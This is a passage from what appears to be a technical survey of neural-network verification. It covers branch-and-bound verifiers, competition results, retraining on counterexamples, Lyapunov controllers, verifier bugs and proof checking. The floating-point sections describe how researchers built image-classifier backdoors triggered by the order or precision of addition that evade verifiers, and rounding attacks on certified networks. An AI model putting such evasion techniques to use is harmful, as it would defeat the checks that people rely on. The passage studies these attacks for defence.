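### How a complete verifier works

The best tools for ReLU networks use branch and bound. Let z be the input to a ReLU unit, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values it can take in the region. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and relu(z) = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and relu(z) = 0. Otherwise the unit is uncertain, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

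αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a bound on the output that is linear in the network's inputs. If this bound does not prove the property, the verifier runs the network at the input where the bound is worst, which may be a counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier picks an uncertain unit and creates two branches, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. That unit is no longer uncertain in either branch, and the extra condition often removes the uncertainty in other units too.

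Intervals could not prove that relu(x) − relu(x) is at most 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Straight lines proved it without a split, but their upper bound is exactly 0.5, so they can't prove that the output is at most 0.1. One split is enough for that, because both units have the same input:

- When x ≥ 0, both units equal x, so the output is x − x = 0.
- When x ≤ 0, both units equal 0, so the output is 0 − 0 = 0.

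The split would not have helped with interval arithmetic, which still gives each unit the range 0 to 1 and their difference the range −1 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The proof succeeds because the verifier keeps the hidden values as expressions in x, which cancel in the subtraction.

A second example ends in a counterexample. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use this small network:

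N(x) = 2 − relu(2x + 8) + 5 · relu(−3x − 7)

The specification is that N(x) ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 0. To keep the ranges finite, we consider only x between −5 and 0. We split on the second unit, which switches at x = −7/3.

- For x between −7/3 and 0, the second unit is off and the first is on. The output is −2x − 6, which is at most −1.33, so the property holds in this branch.
- For x between −5 and −7/3, the second unit is on. The first is uncertain but never negative, so the output is at most 2 + 5(−3x − 7) = −15x − 33. This bound is highest at x = −5, where it equals 42. Running the network at −5 also gives 42, so −5 is a counterexample.

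The competition winner α,β-CROWN is named after two sets of numbers that it tunes with gradients. The first are the slopes α. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the tuning stops at a poor local optimum. The second set, β, accounts for the conditions that define a branch. Suppose a branch requires z ≥ 0 and the verifier needs an upper bound on the output y. For any β ≥ 0, y is at most y + βz throughout the branch. An upper bound on y + βz over the whole original region is therefore also an upper bound on y in the branch.

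Once a branch has no uncertain units, the network is a linear function there, and linear programming finds its exact maximum. With n uncertain units there are at most 2^n branches, so in exact arithmetic the procedure always ends.

### Why no method is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed counterexample is fast, and it is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula.

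The standard hard problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A, or not B, or C". Let a, b and c be network inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. One ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

1 − relu(b − a − c)

This equals 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only choice that makes the clause false, and 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones. Let the first output y₁ be the sum of all the clause values, minus the number of clauses, plus 1. Then y₁ equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

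The inputs might also take values such as 0.5, so a second output has to detect such values. For each input a, the expression relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is 0 at 0 and at 1, and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these expressions. The specification "no input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0" holds exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

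This describes the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them.

### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, have been the field's main test case since Katz and colleagues verified them. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

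Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead checked properties that cover whole ranges of encounters, such as those with an aircraft directly ahead. Let D be the set of such encounters and s(x) the scores. The network must never advise "clear of conflict":

for all x in D: min(s_weak left(x), s_weak right(x), s_strong left(x), s_strong right(x)) < s_clear(x)

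The verifier searches D for a counterexample, an input where s_clear is at most each of the other four scores. These conditions are four linear inequalities, so only the ReLU units make the search difficult.

Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It starts from values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. After splits on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often settled all the rest. On eight simple test properties with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The best general-purpose solver solved three, and two others solved none.

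Reluplex proved the property about aircraft directly ahead for all 42 networks tested in just under eight hours. Another property requires a low score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four others. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and averaged 37,000 splits each, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible on-off patterns.

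A third property requires that in similar encounters, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the counterexamples were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples therefore revealed a mistake in the specification, and retraining the networks to satisfy it would have removed acceptable behaviour.

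By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems include the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

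| Benchmark | What must hold | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten properties of the advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Rewordings of a sentence keep its class | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Changing some or all pixels keeps the class | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Local robustness | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
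| Vision transformers | Local robustness | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | Local robustness | – | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The overall share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 90.9%. Several benchmarks also exclude easy cases, so the figures do not predict the success rate on an arbitrary network.

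A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all its properties. Some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units uncertain. Transformers are harder because they contain operations that straight lines bound less tightly than they bound ReLU.

Splitting accounts for much of the tools' success. The competition included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

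The certified-training benchmark tests how well verifiers handle networks trained to be easier to verify. It uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, the weighted mix of attacks and interval bounds. One of them reaches 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, both higher than those of any network in the earlier comparison at that tolerance. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 cases across the six networks. The benchmark's 60 problems were deliberately chosen to favour slow cases, and they include 18 on which that run timed out.

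Verifier timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. A wider network at the same tolerance has 60.28% certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on another 14.33% of images, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the narrower network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. Choosing the narrower network is still reasonable if the application needs proofs, but the wider one may be more robust.

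#### Wrong answers

Under the competition's scoring rules, one wrong answer loses as many points as fifteen correct answers earn. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 problems and got the other wrong, for 440 points. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 53 with no errors and scored 530.

Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular track without a recorded error, which put it well ahead of tools that researchers had developed over several years.

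When nobody has a counterexample, a verifier's lack of penalties is weak evidence that it is sound. The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark excludes properties for which a strong attack finds a counterexample, so the scorers would probably not notice if ACT wrongly reported that a property holds. ACT may be much better at transformers than its rivals, but its perfect score needs an independent check because the scorers marked it wrong on seven of the eight violated properties in another benchmark.

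#### Progress since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95.4%, in the previous competition. Its share was lower in 2026 because of eight additional benchmarks, on which it solved 82.7% of the problems. On the sixteen benchmarks that appeared in both years, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%.

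Most of that gain came from CIFAR-100, where the share of problems solved rose from 64.5% to 80.0%. The share rose only from 87.5% to 88.5% on TinyImageNet, and it fell from 62.5% to 61.5% on the vision transformers. Differences of about one point mean little, since some of the problems change from year to year.

In the 2025 results, the tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so their results conflict on at least 19 properties. This may be because NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

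### Retraining on counterexamples

When verification fails, the counterexample gives training something to work on. Flinkow and colleagues describe a cycle in which one formula serves both purposes: the developer trains with its logical loss, verifies it, and trains again if the proof fails. Zavatteri and colleagues instead turn each counterexample into training data. Their loop, which comes from research on generating programs automatically, has four steps:

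1. Train the network on the data.
2. Run a complete verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample x and find the permitted output closest to the network's output there.
4. Add this pair to the data, together with nearby pairs that also satisfy the property, and return to step 1.

Suppose the verifier returns x = −3 for the small network N, which outputs 10 at that point. The closest permitted output is 0, so the loop adds the pair (−3, 0). Choosing the closest output keeps the new data near what the network has learned, which should limit the loss of accuracy.

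Retraining needs the extra nearby pairs because a counterexample is usually one of infinitely many. N violates the property at every x below −2.41, and correcting it at −3 alone does not guarantee that the property holds at −4.

The target of zero lies exactly on the limit, so if the retrained network outputs 0.001 at −3, it violates the property even though it has learned the new example almost perfectly. A target slightly inside the permitted range, such as −0.1, would leave room for this error.

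Zavatteri and colleagues tried the loop on a controller for a robot that shares a room with people and animals. The controller's network takes 28 inputs and scores how appropriate each of eight actions is, based on people's judgements of 11,050 situations. The networks they tried had between 54 and 100 hidden units, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers in the competition. Each round needs a complete verification, and changing the weights invalidates any earlier proof.

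#### When the loop ends

The loop may never end. Suppose a network's output must be at least 0 for x between 0 and 1, and the first counterexample is x = 1/2. The retrained network might be correct at 1/2 but fail at 1/4. The next might be correct at both but fail at 1/8, and so on forever, with a narrower dip below 0 each time.

Limiting how sharply the networks' outputs can change rules this out. Let L be a Lipschitz constant that holds for every network in the loop, and suppose that each retrained network satisfies the property by a margin of at least m at all earlier counterexamples. The property then also holds within a distance m/L of each of them. Any new counterexample must therefore be at least that far from all the old ones, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many points spaced that far apart.

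The guarantee can be too weak to be useful because the limit on the number of counterexamples, like the size of a grid of test points, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If m is 0.1, L is 10 and each of five inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the limit is about 10.5 billion. The guarantee also holds only if training always achieves the margin, and gradient descent may get stuck first.

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may run forever, even when a suitable network exists. They still argue that it ends with high probability, because learning theory shows that a finite number of samples is enough for this kind of problem. This does not follow, because the theory limits how often a network errs on random inputs, while the verifier rejects a network for a single error, however rare. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a stronger guarantee for some classes of constraints to future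 work.

### Controllers with a Lyapunov function

Training combined with complete verification is best developed for controllers. A controller is stable if it always brings the system back to a target state, such as hovering in place for a drone. Simulation can't prove stability, because it would need endless runs from infinitely many starting states.

A Lyapunov function V replaces the question about endless runs with a condition on single steps. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If u is the controller and F(x, u(x)) is the state that follows x, the specification is:

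for all x in the region, except the target: V(F(x, u(x))) < V(x)

V is like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom, and every step must reduce V. Suppose a system's deviation x from the target grows by 20% per step without control, so that with a control input u the next state is 1.2x + u. The controller u(x) = −0.7x makes the next state 0.5x, so V(x) = |x| halves at every step. A ReLU network can compute this V exactly, as relu(x) + relu(−x).

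For harder systems, training fits one network for u and another for V together, and it can remove a counterexample by changing either one. The proof requires only that V satisfy the inequality. Once the verifier has proved the inequality, the set of states with V(x) < c is safe to start from, provided that the whole set lies in the verified region, because V falls at every step and so no path can leave the set.

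The competition's Lyapunov benchmark concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Its developers trained the controller and the Lyapunov function V with a method that combines certified training with branch and bound. Each of the 80 specifications covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with c₁ and c₂ chosen randomly. The rings exclude the target, where V can't fall any further and the margin shrinks to zero.

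In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, under a time limit that averaged about 27 seconds per problem. The other tools found at most nine counterexamples and proved nothing. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN had results on this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues include a report from the tool's developers that a new way of discarding parts of the region had more than halved the running time on Lyapunov problems.

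These proofs concern a very small model, with just 275 weights in the whole problem. The drone's motion is itself modelled by a ReLU network, trained to approximate the usual equations so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. The proofs therefore establish stability for the approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

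A related benchmark, cersyve, checks safety certificates, which define a set of states that the system never leaves and where it always satisfies its constraints. The specification covers the entire state space, which has two to six variables, rather than small regions around data points. For each control task, the developers supply one certificate after initial training and another after fine-tuning. In both years, α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve certificates and found counterexamples to the other six, which is consistent with every first version failing and every fine-tuned one passing.

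### Repairing the weights

Retraining changes all the weights and may never produce a network that satisfies the specification. Repair instead calculates new values for a few weights. It is simplest in the last layer, because the output is linear in that layer's weights.

In the small network N, let b be the weight of the second hidden unit, which is currently 5. Between −5 and 0, the graph of N consists of three straight pieces that meet at −4 and −7/3. A straight piece is at most 0 everywhere if it is at most 0 at both ends, so four inputs are enough to check:

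| x | N(x) | Requirement for b |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 + 8b | b ≤ −0.25 |
| −4 | 2 + 5b | b ≤ −0.4 |
| −7/3 | −1.33 | none |
| 0 | −6 | none |

Changing b from 5 to −0.4 therefore repairs the network for every x between −5 and 0. The calculation proves this, so no further verification is necessary. For x above −7/3, the output does not change because the second unit is off. Below that point, the output changes considerably. At x = −3, for example, it falls from 10 to −0.8, which is further than the property requires.

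The difficulty is the number of pieces. A piece has two ends when the network has one input, but with many inputs it is a many-sided region whose corners all need checking. An ε-ball around a 784-pixel picture has 2^784 corners even before the network divides it. Repair with a guarantee for a whole region therefore suits networks with few inputs. Repairing a list of individual inputs takes much less computation but guarantees nothing about the inputs between them.

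Repair of the last layer works best when the specification joins linear comparisons of the outputs with "and". An "or" forces a choice between alternatives in each linear piece of the network, and the number of combinations grows quickly. There may also be no last-layer weights that meet every requirement. Changing earlier layers gives more freedom, but it moves the points where the pieces meet, so the problem is no longer linear. Even the smallest repair to the weights can greatly change behaviour on inputs that the specification doesn't cover, so developers need to measure the accuracy again afterward.

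### Building the constraint into the network

A final layer can also force every output to satisfy the constraint. The simulated car's steering network has to keep its output plus 2x − y strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, where x and y are the current and previous sensor readings. An extra layer could replace the raw output with the nearest number between these limits:

y − 2x − 1.24 and y − 2x + 1.24

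The inequality then holds for any weights. The proof that the car stays on the road relies only on this inequality and the stated assumptions about wind and sensors, so even an untrained network would keep the car on the road, though it might steer badly within the permitted range.

The two dice rules are just as easy to enforce. For each pair of opposite faces, the layer could report only the face with the higher score, so the network would report exactly one face of each pair for every possible picture. Training with QLL seldom achieved this. However, the layer does not ensure that the reported face is correct, and a network that guesses would satisfy the rules equally well.

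Flinkow and colleagues list several general designs of this kind. CCN+ and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer build logical constraints into a dedicated layer. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer extend the idea to non-convex constraints, such as "at most −1 or at least 1". A layer that moves each output to the nearer of these two ranges is discontinuous, so it can satisfy specifications that no continuous network can meet. Logical losses don't depend on the network's architecture, so they can be combined with all these designs.

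A layer that forces the output to satisfy constraints adds computation. Limiting one number to a range takes very little, but finding the nearest point that satisfies many linked constraints means solving an optimisation problem each time the network runs. The layer can also make training harder. When the raw output is well outside its range, the layer overrides it, and a small change to the weights leaves the final value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Training without the layer first, or adding a logical loss on the raw output, can help.

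An output layer can enforce only constraints that can be checked from the current input and output. The Lyapunov condition also involves the next state, so the layer would need a model of the system and a way to search for an action that lowers V. Local robustness is harder still to enforce, because it compares the outputs for different inputs. The layer receives one picture at a time, with no information about which labelled picture it is near or what its correct class is.

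Networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 provide a form of robustness by design. But the guaranteed radius around an image depends on the gap between the two highest scores, so training still has to make that gap large enough.

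## From the verified model to the program that runs

The proof that the simulated car stays on its road treats the steering network as a function on real numbers. A real car would run the network as a program, which rounds most results and may add numbers in a different order. The program may also be built from a different copy of the network than the one the verifier read. Isabelle's code generator leaves a similar gap for loss functions, because it replaces real numbers with floating-point ones.

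Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24), but only the even ones just above that. Suppose the correct class's score is the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and the only other class scores 0.5:

- In real arithmetic the sum is 1, so the correct class wins.
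- In single precision, adding from left to right, 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216. The sum is 0 and the wrong class wins.
- In single precision, cancelling the two large numbers first, the sum is 1 again.
- In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the sum is 1 in either order.

Ordinary networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes. Just above 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so rounding usually matters only when the top two scores are almost tied. But a complete verifier can prove robustness even when the scores are that close, and anyone who chooses the weights can make the numbers differ in size as much as they like.

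### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for near-ties. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and small image classifiers trained to resist attacks. For each picture that MIPVerify had proved robust, they took three steps:

1. They dimmed the picture until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
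2. They used MIPVerify to find the picture in the permitted region where the correct class had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels of that second picture, looking for one that PyTorch would classify differently.

A test of five PyTorch implementations, each on 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, covered 320 cases. In 82 of them, the test found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. The Winograd method, which computes some layers faster but less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

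Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds can certify an image only when it is robust by some margin. But Jia and Rinard also defeated CROWN when they could choose the network's weights.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They added backdoors to a digit classifier, each with a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 or a similar sum and further weights that turn the result into a switch. The network classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly with the switch in one position and only 0.11% with it in the other. Two of these backdoors respond to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of addition.

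The order-based backdoors were run in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten pictures. The easiest backdoor to trigger was active in five settings, the next in one and the hardest in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, changing the batch size from one to ten raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-based backdoor, six missed the next one, and all ten missed both the hardest one and the precision backdoor. The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω is a number so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω. In this order every step is exact, so even interval arithmetic with careful rounding gives exactly 512. A program that starts with ω rounds away every 1 and gets 0.

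Missing the hardest backdoor is less serious, since none of the eight settings triggered it. The precision backdoor works in ordinary single or double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed program that adds numbers in a fixed order, if the interval arithmetic uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. But the order is often unknown or varies between runs, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

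*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and calculates with exact fractions. On three normally trained classifiers, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates at the usual tolerances. A second search found some, but only at tolerances of about two millionths or less.

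Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the large values introduce large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

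Rounding is therefore probably a minor problem for developers who train their own networks and leave some margin, but it is much more serious for anyone who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network.

### Bugs in verifiers and errors in export

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming mistake. *SoundnessBench* tests for such mistakes with 26 small networks trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. It keeps a planted counterexample only if strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find any violation nearby. This leaves 206 properties known to be false, so any verifier that reports a proof of one has a bug. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems so that tool developers cannot assume that every property fails. According to Kaulen and colleagues,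 all the problems in the 2025 competition's version have counterexamples, so that version lacked this safeguard.

The verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported false proofs. On one network with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of values with its average, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties in one of its two modes. Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which incorrectly treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, because it affected both. The library's developers have since fixed it.

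Marabou's 2023 version wrongly reported that it had proved 29 properties of networks with tanh units or a transformer design. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. None of the tools produced a false proof for the fully connected networks or for the convolutional ReLU networks without average pooling.

Even a verifier without bugs may check the wrong network. Developers usually export a network from PyTorch to ONNX, a common exchange format, and the verifier reads the exported file. George and colleagues describe how exporting can change the network. Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs. If the program treats day and night pictures differently and the recorded run used a day picture, the exported copy may lack the night branch. Other export errors, such as a different rule for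 padding the edges of a picture, leave a network that still runs and gives plausible answers.

### How the competition judges near misses

The yearly competition's rules have to define what counts as a counterexample, because programs round differently. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints, which could change the problem. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1, and the output's true maximum in the region is 0.99995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input that gives this maximum would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules.

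Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing ONNX files, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof is penalised.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers cannot use this near miss to penalise a tool that reported a proof.
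- If it misses by more, the answer is incorrect.

In the example, both tools would still earn full points. The organisers call the rule a compromise. It prevents the tolerance from enlarging the region or overturning a proof, and it avoids penalising tools that differ from the reference program only by small numerical errors. But it can't settle cases very close to the boundary, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. If the true maximum were just below 1, ONNX Runtime might compute 1.0000001, and a tool with a correct proof about the mathematical network would lose 150 points. Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but a different program might give the opposite result.

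### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding never changes the car's steering expression by more than 0.01, proving that the expression stays within ±1.24 guarantees that the program's result stays within ±1.25. The bound on the rounding error is essential. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a tolerance of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing by itself.

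Murray calculates such a bound for classifiers. In outline, the check becomes:

lead of the correct class > L · ε + D

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, and D allows for the largest rounding error anywhere in the region. A larger L can't replace D, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check rejects every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. It takes milliseconds per input and certifies almost as many correctly classified images as before, except on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the checker is separate, unverified Python code.

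Jia and Rinard suggest eliminating the rounding errors by restricting the numbers in the network. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The disadvantage is that the developer has to train a network within these restrictions.

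### Proofs for an independent checker

Verifiers can have bugs, so a verifier can produce a proof for a separate program to check. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, while a proof checker can be much simpler.

For a ReLU network, a proof can list the branches of the search and show why each contains no counterexample. Suppose a counterexample in one branch would need x ≥ 0.6, y ≥ 0.6 and x + y ≤ 1. Adding the first two inequalities gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the third. The verifier may need a long search to find the right inequalities, but the checker only has to add them and confirm that the branches cover the whole region.

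The checker itself can have faults. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so its calculations are subject to rounding. Researchers have built another checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this checker as the first of its kind for neural networks.

Producing proofs also makes verification slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the proofs use a lot of memory and that the verifier must switch off any optimisation the proof format does not support. The paper adds support for one such optimisation, in which the verifier works on a smaller network. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and another shows that the result carries over to the original.

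*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from proofs. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof for every "holds" verdict.

Verifying part of a verifier directly is more feasible than verifying all of it. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) verified the algorithm that divides up the input region in VERAPAK, a tool that searches for counterexamples. They modelled the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that it is correct and always finishes.

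### Verifying the floating-point code

General software verifiers can examine the network's program code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses the function x / (|x| + 1) to show why this could be useful. Some networks use this function in place of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that takes longer to compute. In real arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows. At x = 15 its value is 15/16 = 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 the denominator should be 16.00000286, but single precision rounds it up to 16.00000381. The computed value then falls to 0.93749994, a decrease that a verifier can't detect if it assumes real arithmetic.

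Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made no visible difference. The tools have improved unevenly over the years and are not yet a practical way to verify a whole network.

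### One definition in Lean

George and colleagues designed TorchLean to avoid the differences that arise when developers convert a network from one format to another. The developer defines the network once in Lean, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations. TorchLean uses this same graph to run the network, compute its gradients and check bounds on its output. Lean also checks the dimensions of every array, which catches some mistakes that ordinary software would silently accept.

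The main theorem concerns backpropagation, the method that computes gradients by working backwards through the graph. Let F be the function that the graph computes, DF(x) its matrix of derivatives at x, and s a list with one number for each output:

backprop(x, s) = DF(x)ᵀ s

When F has a single output, such as a loss, and s = 1, the result is the gradient. Suppose the loss is wx + w². The weight w appears in two terms, so the program must add their contributions, x and 2w. The theorem guarantees that backpropagation does this correctly for every graph with matching dimensions, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct. The theorem assumes real arithmetic, and ReLU needs extra conditions at zero, where it has no derivative.

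A proof about a trained network usually does not depend on how training computed the gradients. The theorem matters more when the specification itself contains a derivative. For example, the stability of a continuously acting controller depends on how fast the Lyapunov function V changes as the system moves, which involves the gradient of V.

George and colleagues also prove that translating a program into a graph preserves its results, but only for a restricted class of programs. They prove that interval bounds are sound for selected operations. To handle rounding, they define single-precision arithmetic bit by bit in Lean and prove that its basic operations give the correctly rounded real result, unless a number becomes too large or undefined.

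These proofs do not cover the fast code that runs large networks, including GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a graphics processor. TorchLean specifies what each kernel should compute, but that the kernel matches this specification is an assumption, which developers can test. Lean's trusted core also does not cover Lean's own fast floating-point numbers.

On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, TorchLean's own bounds proved up to six properties, but this result relies on Lean's fast floating-point numbers. An external tool reported 13, but its results count as checked only after Lean has replayed the certificates. The bit-by-bit arithmetic avoids relying on the fast numbers but is much slower. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

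The table lists what a developer must still trust after using each of these methods.

| Method | What must still be trusted |
|---|---|
| Allowance for rounding (Murray) | The Python certifier, several assumed facts about matrices, the copy of the weights, and hardware that follows the standard rounding rules |
| Restricted numbers (Jia and Rinard) | The bound on the rounding error, the verifier and the exported copy |
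| Proof for an independent checker | The checker, the exported copy, and the deployed program's rounding and order of addition |
| Proof about part of a verifier (Davis and colleagues) | The rest of the verifier, the match between the Dafny model and the real code, the exported copy and the deployed arithmetic |
| Verification of the C code (Manino and colleagues) | The software verifier, its model of the mathematical library, the compiler and the processor |
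| TorchLean (George and colleagues) | Lean's core, the import of outside networks, unproved parts of the translation, fast floating-point arithmetic, GPU kernels and the hardware |

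## From the proven property to the behaviour that was wanted

A program can compute exactly what the verifier assumed and still not do what people wanted. People want a steering network to keep the car on the road, so someone has to prove that the verified property, a sum between −1.25 and 1.25, ensures this.

### The embedding gap

The simulated car's sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road in metres. Networks learn best from numbers on a common scale, so the program converts each reading x from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, using (x + 4)/8, before passing it to the network. Daggitt and colleagues call this conversion an embedding. The converted numbers have no units, and a picture may become many thousands of them. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about these numbers with a proof about the things they represent.

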